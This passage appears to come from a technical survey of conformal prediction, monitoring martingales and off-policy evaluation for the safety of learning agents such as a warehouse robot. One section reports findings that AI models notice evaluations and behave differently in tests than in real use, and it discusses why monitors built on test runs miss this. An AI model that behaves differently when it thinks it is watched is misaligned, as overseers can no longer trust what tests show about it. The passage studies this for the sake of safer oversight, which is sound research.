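Safety depends on the sum of α and the gap. Under this drift, the fixed weights that minimize this sum are 1 for the 99 most recent encounters and 0 for all others. The threshold is then the largest of those 99 scores, with α = 0.01 and a gap of 0.0099, so the miss rate is guaranteed to be at most about 2%. In general, if the distance grows by ε per step, the lowest miss rate that the bound can guarantee is about 2√ε. Guaranteeing 0.1% would require a drift of at most one part in four million per step. The true miss rate may be much lower than the bound, but this method can't prove that.

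A sudden change is easier to handle once enough time has passed. If the last change happened k encounters ago and nothing has drifted since, weights that shrink by 1% for each encounter further back limit the gap to 0.99^k, which is 0.37 after 100 encounters and 0.05 after 300.

The gap adds to α instead of multiplying it. Two extra percentage points hardly matter when α is 10%, but they would make a target of 0.1% meaningless. (Barber and colleagues also give a multiplicative version, under the stronger assumption that most of the data come from a single distribution and a small share is contaminated.)

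### Electricity records

The weights also help on real data with unknown drift. Barber and colleagues predicted the flow of electricity between two Australian states from prices and demand at 3,444 points in time from 1996 to 1999, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2%, and its coverage stayed low for a long stretch in the middle of the record, when the flow was noisier. With weights of 0.99^k, coverage rose to 89.0%, and the average interval widened from 0.565 to 0.606.

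Favouring recent data in the prediction model as well gave the best result, with 89.3% coverage and narrower intervals (0.527 wide on average). The theorem covers such a model only if the method swaps the new case with a randomly chosen old one before fitting. When the researchers shuffled the records to make them exchangeable, all three methods covered about 90%.

These are measurements rather than guarantees, because the bound can't be computed without knowing the distances. Choosing sensible weights takes much less knowledge. An engineer who believes only that the drift is gradual has a reason to give recent data more weight.

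### The same bound for risk

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) extended the bound from coverage to any loss between A and B that never increases as predictions become more cautious. The average of such a loss differs between two distributions by at most (B − A) times the distance between them, so the expected loss is at most α plus (B − A) times the weighted average distance.

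For a yes-or-no loss such as a constraint violation, B − A is 1. In the drifting warehouse, suppose each case is now a whole run. With weights of 0.99^k, the 1,000 past runs count about as much as 99 unweighted runs, so at α = 0.05 the rule allows a weighted total of about four failures. The violation probability is then at most 7%, which is α plus the 2% gap.

The extra term grows with the range of the loss. If the loss is a repair bill of up to $100,000, a weighted distance of 0.02 can add as much as $2,000 to the guaranteed expected cost, even if large bills have been rare.

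Farinhas and colleagues also give a reason for exponential weights. They look for weights that keep the gap small but are spread over many cases, because minimizing the gap alone would mean ignoring all the calibration data. If the distance grows steadily with age, the solution is exponential decay, such as 0.99^k.

### A margin set in advance

Robust conformal prediction allows for a change in conditions by enlarging the threshold beforehand. Engineers choose a radius r, and the method finds a threshold for which the guarantee holds under every distribution of scores within distance r of the calibration distribution.

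If a threshold covers 95% of scores under the old distribution, it covers at least 90% under any distribution within total variation distance 0.05. With 99 calibration scores, a target error rate of α = 0.1 and a shift of up to r = 0.05, the robot uses the 95th smallest score as its threshold instead of the 90th. If r is as large as α, the threshold is infinite, so a 1% target error rate requires r to be smaller than 0.01.

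The Lévy–Prokhorov distance can suit a physical system better than total variation distance, under which a shift of 0.1 m in every score could count as a very large change. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance lets every score move by a small amount and a small share of scores move anywhere. If every score may grow by 0.1 m and 3% of encounters may change completely, the robot takes the 93rd smallest score and adds 0.1 m.

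Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, combined this method with synthetic data to plan safe paths among moving agents. They assume that the surroundings vary with something the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. Before deployment, they train a generative model to produce trajectories, or prediction errors, for any given density. During deployment the system works in a loop:

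1. It observes the current density and generates calibration data for it.
2. It computes a robust threshold, with a margin for the difference between the generated data and reality.
3. It plans a path that keeps clear of the resulting regions around other agents, and repeats.

The score of a whole run is again the largest scaled prediction error, here taken over all agents and time steps. In a crowd simulator, the method met its guaranteed safety level under several kinds of shift, while an earlier planner calibrated on one fixed dataset had more violations. The margin was necessary even when the synthetic data were close to the real data.

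This approach replaces the distance between old and new traffic with a hopefully smaller one between generated and real traffic, but that smaller distance still needs an upper bound. Generating more trajectories makes the threshold more precise but doesn't correct a model whose training data included no running pedestrians. The generator must also account for any reaction of the other agents to the vehicle.

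### The distance is usually unknown

Both approaches turn a known distance into a guarantee, but neither provides the distance. Data alone cannot put an upper limit on it either, at least for continuous scores and without further assumptions. Two batches of scores that look alike could have come from two huge but finite lists of possible values, with no value on both lists. The distance between those two distributions would be 1, even though samples of ordinary size would look as if they came from the same smooth curve.

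Engineers can estimate something weaker, such as how often new scores exceed the current threshold. But this requires new runs with known outcomes, and with enough of those they could recalibrate instead. Barber and colleagues leave open whether a method could use a particular dataset to determine if coverage is likely to hold.

Long trajectories make the problem worse because small differences accumulate. Suppose workers have a 50% chance of carrying something at each step by day and a 60% chance by night, independently of other steps. The day and night distributions are 0.1 apart for a single step, about 0.53 apart for a run of 50 steps, and about 0.98 apart for 500 steps. If all the calibration runs took place by day, the coverage gap at night can be as large as the distance between the distributions of whole runs. In that worst case, 90% coverage would fall to about 37% for the shorter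 runs and to zero for the longer ones.

These figures are too pessimistic if carrying something barely affects how well the robot predicts movement. The coverage bound still holds when distance is measured on the scores instead of the full data, and summarising data can never increase the distance between distributions, a property that Barber and Tibshirani call information monotonicity. If day and night runs produce the same prediction errors, there is no gap. Barber and colleagues give an example where the inputs form a time series, so swaps are easy to detect, but the distance between the prediction errors before and after a swap shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows.

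A single well-chosen score per run also hides irrelevant changes. But any claim that the score distance is at most 0.02 is still an assumption about the future, so engineers usually keep checking for signs that it has failed.

### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale performs this check as a betting game. After each encounter, the monitor computes a conformal p-value, which is the share of all prediction errors so far that are at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. A p-value of 0.03 means the new error is among the largest 3%. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

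Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and bets, before each encounter, that the next error will be among the largest tenth. The money doubles if the bet wins and shrinks to 8/9 of its value if it loses. Under exchangeability this is a fair game, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. Three large errors in the first five encounters would turn the $1 into 2³ × (8/9)², or about $6.32. The bettor's wealth in a fair game is a nonnegative martingale if it never goes below zero, and growing wealth is evidence against exchangeability.

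The wealth that triggers an alarm can be set using Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Under this inequality, a bettor who starts with $1 in such a game has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching $c. To see why, suppose the bettor quits on reaching $c. No quitting rule can make a fair game favourable, so the expected final wealth is at most $1. If the bettor reaches $c with probability P, the expected final wealth is at least c × P, so P is at most 1/c.

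An alarm set at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding falsely, even if the robot runs for decades. The guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning it holds at every moment simultaneously, so engineers can check the wealth whenever they like. To keep the probability of a false alarm at or below δ, they set the alarm at 1/δ dollars.

The bettor must choose each bet before seeing the next p-value but can learn from past ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) splits the money among betting on small p-values, betting on large ones and not betting, and shifts it as evidence comes in. It can therefore detect errors that become unusually small as well as unusually large.

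### Which changes deserve an alarm?

A test of exchangeability also reacts to harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from medical records. If more young patients arrive, the data change, but there is no reason to retrain the model because young patients are usually easier to predict. In a test on medical spending data, the researchers introduced a shift after 500 cases. The standard method's coverage rose above its 90% target, but its martingale still raised an alarm.

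Their system avoids this with a second martingale that tracks only the inputs. When it detects a change, the system estimates how the mix of inputs has shifted and reweights the calibration scores to match. The main martingale then bets against the reweighted p-values. If the correction works, these p-values are uniform again and the main martingale's wealth stays low.

The two martingales also help identify the cause of an alarm. If both have grown, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to correct. If only the main one has grown, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as it would if a new infection were unusually severe in children. In an image test, slight changes in brightness triggered an alarm in the standard method but not in the weighted one, which did raise an alarm when strong corruption affected 70% of the images.

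The theory needed a correction. The first four versions of the paper omitted an assumption that makes the weighted p-values independent, and the authors later found a counterexample with just three observations. The fifth version requires that, once the collection of past data is known, the order in which they arrived has no further influence on the next case. The experiments satisfy this, so their results stand. An agent often would not. If a robot slows down after a near miss, its next encounter depends on what happened most recently, and the corrected theorem would not cover it. (The robot is an inference from the theorem, not an example in the paper.)

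### What a late alarm costs

Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm but not the time it takes to detect a real change. At a false alarm probability of 1%, the conformal martingales in the WATCH experiments took an average of 115 to 192 observations to detect a harmful change, depending on the dataset. A method that tracked missed predictions directly took 475 to 813. Prinster and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the extra data that the direct method must set aside.

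Engineers can shorten the delay a little by accepting occasional false alarms. With a rule that allows one false alarm per 20,000 observations on average, the martingale methods needed 102 to 157 observations to detect a change. The direct method was nearly as fast under this rule, at 111 to 193, and matched them on bicycle rental data.

During the delay, the agent works without its guarantee. Suppose the share of errors in the top tenth doubles to 20%. The $2 bet described above is the best one for this change. If the pool of old scores is large, the bet's wealth reaches $100 after about 104 encounters. In that time, the robot's discs miss about 21 workers instead of the usual 10. That may be acceptable if a miss makes the robot stop abruptly, but not if it causes a collision.

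Changes in the rate of rare failures take longer to detect. If the monitor records only whether each run fails, and the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, a bettor who knows exactly what change to expect needs about 1,200 runs to reach $100. If the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the same bettor needs about 12,000. In both cases about 24 failures happen before the alarm, 12 more than expected at the original rate. A tenfold increase can be detected after about three failures. Because the alarm comes only after failures have happened, this kind of monitoring is inadequate for a failure that must never happen even once.

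Graded scores can give an earlier warning. If a robot starts passing people at 0.6 m instead of 0.9 m, its scores change before it hits anyone. This works only if near misses become more common before failures do, which engineers would have to establish separately.

Slow changes are harder to detect than sudden ones. Even with the best possible bet, it takes about 2,200 encounters to detect a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of errors that rank in the top tenth. By then a standard martingale has added all those encounters to its pool, so the new errors have started to look normal. Conditions may therefore have changed even if the monitor raises no alarm, because it may have placed the wrong bets or not yet seen enough data.

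### An agent that recognises a test

The change could also come from the agent itself, if it notices that it is in a test and acts differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models before release, reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening (summarised in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A Chinese news account of this work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation.

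The link to exchangeability is an inference, not an AISI finding. Calibration runs are tests, and the next run is real work. If the agent can tell them apart and this affects its score, the real run's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. Thinking about a test doesn't weaken the guarantee unless it changes what the agent does.

Let r be the share of real runs that would have ended differently if the agent had taken them for tests. If tests and real runs are otherwise alike, the failure rate in real work is at most the failure rate in tests plus r. After 299 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in tests is 1%. If r is 5%, the bound for real work is 6%. Giving more weight to recent tests would not lower it, because recent tests differ from real work as much as older ones do.

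Nobody knows r for current models, and the evidence is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

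For those models, a bound calculated from test runs would probably have been too cautious. But the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose, so a later model that guesses correctly might look safer in tests than it is in use.

Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states during automated audits and found that awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about the direction or size of that influence. The 43% is not an estimate of r, because a changed choice need not turn a success into a failure, but it gives no reason to assume that r is close to zero.

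A betting monitor that sees only test runs cannot detect that an agent behaves differently in real work. If the agent behaves consistently in every test, its test scores are exchangeable and the monitor's wealth stays low. The monitor must rank real runs among the test runs, so someone must score the real runs reliably. If the scorer misses a failure, that run gets an ordinary score and adds no evidence of change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's summary, found that some of the properties needed for reliable scoring are weakening faster than expected.

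Engineers can avoid the comparison by calibrating on real work from the start. They pick runs at random for a careful audit after the agent has finished them. The agent's behavior therefore cannot depend on which runs are audited, so the audited runs are exchangeable with the others from the same period, even if the agent behaves differently when it detects a test. If 299 independent runs chosen this way contain no failure, the 1% bound applies to real work as long as conditions stay the same. However, the audit can only find harm after it has happened.

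## Can reweighting correct for data that the agent itself selected?

A learning agent keeps changing which cases it encounters. Engineers often know much more about this change than about an outside change, such as a new night shift, because the agent's own software made the choices. If the warehouse robot's planner picks aisles at random and logs the probabilities, engineers can calculate how far the new mix of aisles differs from the old one.

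### Counting each case by its likelihood ratio

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to use such knowledge when the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same. The method weights each calibration case by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its input under the new mix divided by its probability under the old one.

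Suppose 80% of the robot's calibration encounters came from wide aisles and 20% from narrow ones, and a new planner splits its time evenly between the two. A wide-aisle case then has weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a narrow-aisle case has weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weights determine the threshold by the same rule as for drifting data, where the engineers fixed the weights in advance and a coverage gap remained. Because the weights now depend on the inputs, there is no gap if the ratios are correct.

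The proof again uses a bag of 100 cases in unknown order. Ninety-nine came from the old mix, and the last came from the new one. A narrow-aisle case has four times the weight of a wide-aisle case, so it is four times as likely to be the one that came last. In general, case i came last with probability wᵢ/(w₁ + … + w₁₀₀). These probabilities add up to at most α for the cases with scores above the threshold, so the new score is above the threshold with probability at most α.

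The new case's own weight can make the result useless. Suppose all 99 calibration cases have weight 1, but the new encounter happens in a passage that the planner has made 20 times as common relative to everywhere else. The new case then has weight 20, so 20/119 of the total weight, or 16.8%, is assigned to an infinite score. The 99 known scores have only 83.2% of the weight, which is less than the required 90%, so the disc is unbounded and the robot must treat every position as possibly occupied. This is reasonable because encounters elsewhere are weak evidence about a passage that the robot hardly ever visited.

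With n calibration cases, the disc is finite only if the new case's weight is at most nα/(1 − α) times the average calibration weight. For 99 cases, this limit is 11 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.01 it is 1, so any input that the agent has made more common than the average calibration case gets an unbounded disc. With 999 cases, the limits are 111 at α = 0.1 and about 10 at α = 0.01.

Uneven weights also reduce precision. If the robot's record has 79 wide-aisle and 20 narrow-aisle cases, the formula for effective sample size gives about 63 instead of 99. Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA aerofoils, making certain kinds of measurement more common in the test data. Averaged over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases against a target of 90%, while the weighted method covered 90.8%. The weighted method's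 coverage varied more from split to split, by about as much as its smaller effective sample size would explain.

### Ratios that nobody logged

Those weights were exact because the researchers had created the shift themselves. They also estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. An input with estimated probability p of being new gets a weight proportional to p/(1 − p). Average coverage was 91.0% with each of two kinds of classifier, but one, a random forest, sometimes produced much longer intervals. In about 2% of cases it assigned an input a probability of 1 of being new, which would make the weight infinite, so the researchers kept its probabilities between 1% and 99%.

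Barber and Tibshirani restate a bound on how much coverage can fall when the weights are wrong. If the weights are scaled to average 1 over the calibration distribution, coverage falls by at most half their average absolute error. If the engineers assume the robot spends half its time in narrow aisles but it actually spends 60%, the bound is 10 percentage points, so 90% coverage could fall to 80%.

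The aerofoil data had only five input variables. *Conformal Policy Control* attributes the limited practical use of conformal methods under distribution shift to the difficulty of computing such quantities, particularly in high-dimensional spaces. A camera image has millions of pixel values, and nobody can write down its probability. That probability is not needed if the planner changes only the choice of aisle and the images seen in each aisle keep their distribution, because the image terms then cancel and the ratio for the aisle is enough.

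Reweighting still fails if the distribution of outcomes for a given input has changed, as it did for the language models that followed the crowd in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*. Even a defender who knew in advance which questions would come with pressure from other agents would have to give them all the same weight. Counting the other agents' messages as part of the input would formally make this covariate shift, but the defender would then need to know the probability of the messages an attacker will send, which have no fixed distribution.

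### When the calibration data influence the choice

Covariate shift also assumes that the new mix does not depend on the calibration cases. Suppose ten aisles are identical, with 99 calibration encounters in each. A planner computes a 90% radius for every aisle and sends the robot to the aisle with the smallest one. Ordinary weights count only the 99 cases from that aisle, so its radius stays the same. But that radius was the smallest partly by chance, so on average it covers only about 85% of new encounters in the chosen aisle.

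This is feedback covariate shift with one round of feedback. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, defined it and found weights that restore the guarantee. Their main application was protein design, in which a laboratory measures some proteins, trains a model on the results and uses it to propose a better protein. The weight of calibration case i is now a ratio of two probabilities:

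- the probability that the agent would have selected input i if it had learned from the other n − 1 cases and the new one
- the probability of input i in the original data.

In the aisle example, suppose the new encounter produces a large error. If that error had replaced a small one in the record, the radius for that aisle might have been large enough that the planner would have gone elsewhere. In that case, the small error gets a weight of zero. Removing weight from small errors raises the threshold, which offsets the planner's tendency to choose aisles where the recorded errors happened to be small.

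The new outcome is unknown, so the method tries each possible value and keeps those whose score passes. Coverage is then at least 1 − α for any model and any number of cases. The proof requires that the order of the data does not affect the agent's selection and that the agent never selects an input with zero probability in the original data.

The direct method takes a lot of computation. With 96 proteins and 111 candidate values for the new measurement, it trains 97 × 111 = 10,767 models. For some simple models, including ridge regression, each prediction is a linear function of the candidate value, so 97 models are enough.

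A less demanding solution is to let the agent learn from one batch of data and calibrate on another. Given the learning batch, the policy is fixed and independent of the calibration cases, so ordinary weights work again. They keep working over many rounds if neither the calibration cases nor the radius computed from them influences the planner. However, the original cases become less relevant as the policy changes, and the weight of each new case may grow until the discs are unbounded. Adding recent encounters to the calibration set keeps it relevant, but the agent selected those encounters based on earlier ones, so the dependence returns.

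### Every possible order

Multistep feedback covariate shift occurs when the agent selects cases one after another, using everything it has seen so far to make each selection. A separate ratio for each case is no longer enough because, as *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* points out, such ratios account for the difference between two policies but not for the dependence between successive cases.

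Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, go back to the bag and ask how likely each case is to have come last. If f is the joint probability density of the whole sequence, the answer follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(case i came last, given the bag) = (sum of f over all orders that end with case i) / (sum of f over all orders).

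These probabilities are the weights. The rest of the proof is the same as before, so coverage is at least 1 − α for any sequence with a density. If the data are exchangeable, every order has the same density and each of the n + 1 cases gets weight 1/(n + 1). Under covariate shift, the formula reduces to the likelihood ratios of Tibshirani and colleagues.

In an invented example of how the formula works, the robot starts in a wide or narrow aisle with equal probability. It stays in the same kind of aisle with probability 0.8 after an encounter that goes well and 0.2 after one that goes badly. The bag contains three encounters: A (wide, went well), B (narrow, went badly) and C (narrow, went well).

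| Order | Probability of the second and third choices |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| B, A, C | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| C, B, A | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |

The total is 1.08. Orders that end with A contribute 0.68, so A came last with probability 63%. B and C each came last with probability 18.5%. If the data were exchangeable, each of the three would have come last with probability one third.

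The table never uses the probability that an encounter in a narrow aisle goes badly. The full density of a sequence is the product of the probability of each input given everything before it and the probability of each outcome given its input. Reordering the cases only rearranges the outcome terms, so their product stays the same and cancels from the numerator and denominator of the formula. Only the agent's selection probabilities remain, and its own software can supply those. The guarantee can therefore be distribution-free with respect to how people in the aisles behave, which nobody knows.

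The theorem allows choices that depend on the order of past events, as they do in this example. The corrected theory behind WATCH does not allow this, but WATCH must also make its p-values independent of one another. The theorem's guarantee applies to each round separately, so over 70 rounds at α = 0.1, the expected number of misses is at most 7, however the rounds depend on each other.

### Too many orders to count

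Three cases have six possible orders, and 42 cases have about 10⁵¹. If, as is common, the first 32 cases are independent draws and the agent's model ignores the order of its data, the calculation only has to consider which case fills each of the ten later places. That still leaves about 5 × 10¹⁵ arrangements.

Prinster and colleagues therefore use only the selection probabilities from the last d rounds. With d = 3, the same problem has 68,880 combinations. In their timing test, which started with 16 calibration cases, computing the weights took 1.6 milliseconds at d = 3 and 14 seconds at d = 6. Each extra round multiplied the time by about 20, and at that rate d = 10 would take about a month.

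Sampling is an alternative to truncation. In *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, Nair and Janson (2023) draw random rearrangements of the data and weight each one by its likelihood ratio. The test stays valid however few rearrangements they draw, as long as the calculation includes the observed order. Too few draws make the test less informative, so the prediction sets grow. Barber and Tibshirani developed a sampling version of their general conformal method for the same reason.

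### Proteins and active learning

Prinster and colleagues tested the truncated weights on a library of 8,192 fluorescent proteins, every combination of two parent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Another laboratory had already measured each protein's brightness in red and in blue, so the researchers could simulate an agent that repeatedly picks a protein, receives a noisy measurement and retrains. The agent picked each protein with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), so a larger λ more strongly favored proteins with high predictions. At λ = 8, a protein predicted to be 0.5 brighter than another was about 55 times as likely to be picked.

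In the first experiment, the agent began with 32 random proteins and picked five more, one per round, using ridge regression and d = 2. Over 1,000 random seeds, the average coverage of the multistep intervals stayed above the 90% target in all five rounds for both colours. Ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage, as did the one-round method of Fannjiang and colleagues in rounds two to four, where the multistep intervals were wider.

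The second experiment used a small neural network, with 32 proteins for training, 32 for calibration, ten rounds, λ = 5 and 500 seeds. The multistep method kept its coverage in all ten rounds with both d = 3 and d = 4, with nearly identical results. The baselines' coverage again fell below the target, and more initial data made them worse, possibly because a better model proposes more extreme proteins.

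Some of the intervals were infinite, both for the multistep method and for the one-round baseline. With 32 calibration cases and α = 0.1, this happens once a new protein's weight is only about 3.6 times the average calibration weight. An infinite interval always contains the true value, so average coverage can meet the target even when the finite intervals fall short. If a quarter of the intervals were infinite, the finite ones could have only 87% coverage and the average would still be 90%.

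The longest test was on active learning, in which an agent requests labels for the cases where its model is most uncertain. It used 350 random seeds and four public datasets, on aerofoil noise, crime, medical spending and blog comments. The agent began with 64 training cases and only 16 calibration cases, then made 70 requests. With d = 3, average coverage stayed at the target on all four datasets. Ordinary conformal prediction, the one-round method and a method that adjusts its threshold after each hit or miss all lost coverage.

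To prevent infinite intervals, Prinster and colleagues also capped the agent's selection probabilities so that a new case's one-round weight stayed below a share α of the total. The cap loosened as calibration data accumulated. With the cap, every interval on the same four datasets was finite and coverage did not suffer. The agent's predictions sometimes improved more slowly at first, but on most datasets they reached similar accuracy in the long run. The researchers describe the underlying conflict as a dilemma between control, which involves change, and statistics, which requires consistency.

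### How much "any data distribution" covers

The paper's title is accurate but easy to misread. The theorem shows that for every distribution with a density f, some method has valid coverage, but it does not provide one method that works for every distribution, because the weights depend on f. An engineer who knew f completely would hardly need conformal prediction, since f already determines which outcomes are likely. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that f is often unknown and that the general formula is impractical to compute.

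The theorem is useful between these extremes, when the unknown part of f cancels. According to Barber and Tibshirani, the engineers need the ratio between the densities of any two orders of the same data, but not the density itself. They can compute these ratios from the robot's logs as long as workers in a given aisle behave the same way whatever the robot did earlier. If the workers learn from the robot's past visits, the outcome terms differ between orders and no longer cancel.

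Reweighting also gives useful prediction sets only if the agent's selections are random enough. Suppose a planner always picks the single best option from a continuous range. If the data had come in almost any other order, it would have picked a different option, so nearly every other order has probability zero. The new case then gets all the weight, and the prediction set contains every possible outcome, which makes it valid but uninformative. An agent that sometimes explores gets smaller sets, but exploring may be dangerous.

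The theorem does not apply to the truncated weights. In the three-encounter example, using only the last choice changes the encounters' probabilities of having come last from 63%, 18.5% and 18.5% to about 42%, 42% and 17%. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.23. Three cases are too few for a 90% set, but by Barber and Tibshirani's general bound, an error of this size in a larger problem could lower coverage by up to 23 percentage points. Prinster and colleagues do not bound this error for their experiments. In the active-learning test, the weights ignored earlier selections in at least 67 of the 70 rounds. Coverage in those rounds was good on four datasets, which is encouraging, but engineers would have to measure it again before relying on it for a different agent.

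## What can past runs say about a policy that has not been tried?

Before installing a new policy, engineers want to know how whole runs would go under it, preferably without running it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from runs of an older policy. It is most useful where trying a bad policy could harm people or lose money, as in medicine or advertising.

### One future run or the average of many

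The return of a run is a number measuring how well it went, such as the parcels delivered minus penalties for near misses. Engineers can ask for an interval that contains the next run's return, or for a lower bound on the average return. Suppose the warehouse robot delivers between 20 and 60 parcels in most runs. A 90% interval for the next run stays about that wide however many runs the engineers log, while the lower bound on the average approaches the true average, say 41, as they log more.

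Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, argue for the single-run interval in fields such as medicine, where a doctor needs to know the range of outcomes for one patient. In their simulations, intervals based on two standard estimators of the average fell clearly short of 90% coverage for individual outcomes.

For constraint violations, the average loss matters more, because the average of a yes-or-no loss is the risk of a violation. A prediction set for the next run is of little use because, if 5% of runs contain a violation, a set containing only "no violation" is right 95% of the time.

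### Weighting whole runs

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each observation and outcome. The environment's terms are the same under both policies. They cancel when we divide the run's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, which leaves the run's weight:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π₀(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / π₀(a_T|s_T)].

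Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the old one, and aₜ is the agent's action after observing sₜ. In the earlier example, the old planner chose wide aisles 80% of the time and the new one chose them 50% of the time. A run that went through a wide aisle and then two narrow ones has weight w = 0.625 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 3.9, because the new planner would produce it about 3.9 times as often as the old one. The average of w × return over the old runs is therefore an unbiased estimate of the new policy's average return.

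This calculation has three conditions:

- The action probabilities must be on record or accurately estimated. Small errors compound: if the log shows every old probability 2% too low, the weight of a 50-step run is 2.7 times too large.
- Nothing outside the record may influence both the action and the outcome. If an operator steers the robot away from spills that the log does not mention, the aisles it avoided look safer than they are.
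- The old policy must sometimes have taken every action that the new one might take.

### What length costs

Even when all three conditions hold, long runs can make the estimate useless. If the squared likelihood ratio averages 1.1 per step, independently over 50 steps, the squared weight of a run averages 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Since the weights average 1, the effective sample size of n logged runs is about n/117, so a thousand logged runs are roughly as informative as nine runs of the new policy.

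A modest change in policy can produce an average of 1.1. Suppose the old robot turned left at half of all junctions, at random. The table shows what 1,000 of its runs are worth for a new policy that turns left more often.

| Left turns under the new policy | Average squared ratio per step | Effective runs, 10 steps | Effective runs, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.01 | 905 | 608 |
| 60% | 1.04 | 676 | 141 |
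| 65.8% | 1.10 | 386 | 9 |
| 70% | 1.16 | 227 | less than 1 |

With continuous actions, the average squared weight can be infinite. If a steering angle follows a bell curve, this happens when the new policy's variance is at least twice the old one's. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) therefore requires a finite variance and gives a bound that depends on it. For returns between 0 and 1 and independent runs, the new policy's average return is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the weighted average minus

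√((1 − δ) × E[w²] / (δn)).

With E[w²] = 117, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 runs, the penalty is about 1.5, and it is subtracted from a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 takes about 223,000 runs.

### Cutting off the largest weights

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, found a tighter lower bound by cutting off the largest values. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, then replace each weighted return above a threshold c with c itself. This can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound on the new average is also a lower bound on the original one. If Y is the weighted return after the cut, with sample mean Ȳ and sample variance V, then with probability at least 1 − δ

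average return ≥ Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The method chooses c using a separate 5% of the data. The bound holds exactly for any number of independent runs with known action probabilities, and the runs may come from several old policies. It still holds if the new policy takes actions that the old policy never took. Runs containing those actions are missing from the data and count as zero, which lowers the bound.

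One test of the bound used 100,000 runs, each 20 steps long, of mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest in the data was about 316, but in theory one could exceed a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the largest possible value, gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, while the new method gave 0.154.

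They also tested it on an advertising simulator trained on data from a large company's website. Visitors clicked on an average of 0.0765 advertisements in 20 steps under the old policy and 0.086 under the new one. Two million simulated visitors were enough for a 95% lower bound of 0.077, just above the old policy's average, and five million raised it to 0.0803.

*High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) points out that cutting off large values does not give a valid upper bound. Engineers who want to limit violations should therefore give each safe run a return of 1 and each run with a violation a return of 0, and bound the average from below. If they weighted the violations instead, any dangerous action missing from the old data would count as harmless.

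Even then, proving a low violation rate from reweighted runs is hard. With E[w²] = 117 and no violations, the square-root term falls to 0.01 only after about 8.6 million runs if the engineers cut nothing off. Lowering c would reduce this term, but it would also reduce the average. If the engineers ran the new policy itself, they could establish a 1% bound with 299 runs without a violation.

The comparison is much better when engineers can put a small cap on the weight of a whole run. If no run is more than 2.5 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, the new policy's violation probability is at most 2.5 times the old one's. A 1% bound for the new policy then needs only a 0.4% bound for the old one, which takes 748 clean runs. The cap must apply to whole runs, though. In the 65.8% row of the table, a run of 50 left turns has a weight of about 900,000.

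### Bounds that allow continual checking

In the advertising test, Thomas and colleagues collected data on the extra three million visitors because the first guaranteed improvement was too small to justify a switch. Each 95% bound is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. A team that keeps adding data until the bound looks good enough has more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

Anytime-valid bounds remove this problem. Researchers have developed them mainly for contextual bandits, a simpler setting in which an agent sees a context, takes one action and receives one reward, without affecting later contexts. Each case involves only one likelihood ratio, so the ratio does not grow with the length of a run.

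*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) builds such a bound from betting games like those that detect a loss of exchangeability. For each possible value v of the new policy's average reward, an imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets that the true average is higher. Every case multiplies the bettor's money by

1 + λ(w × reward − v),
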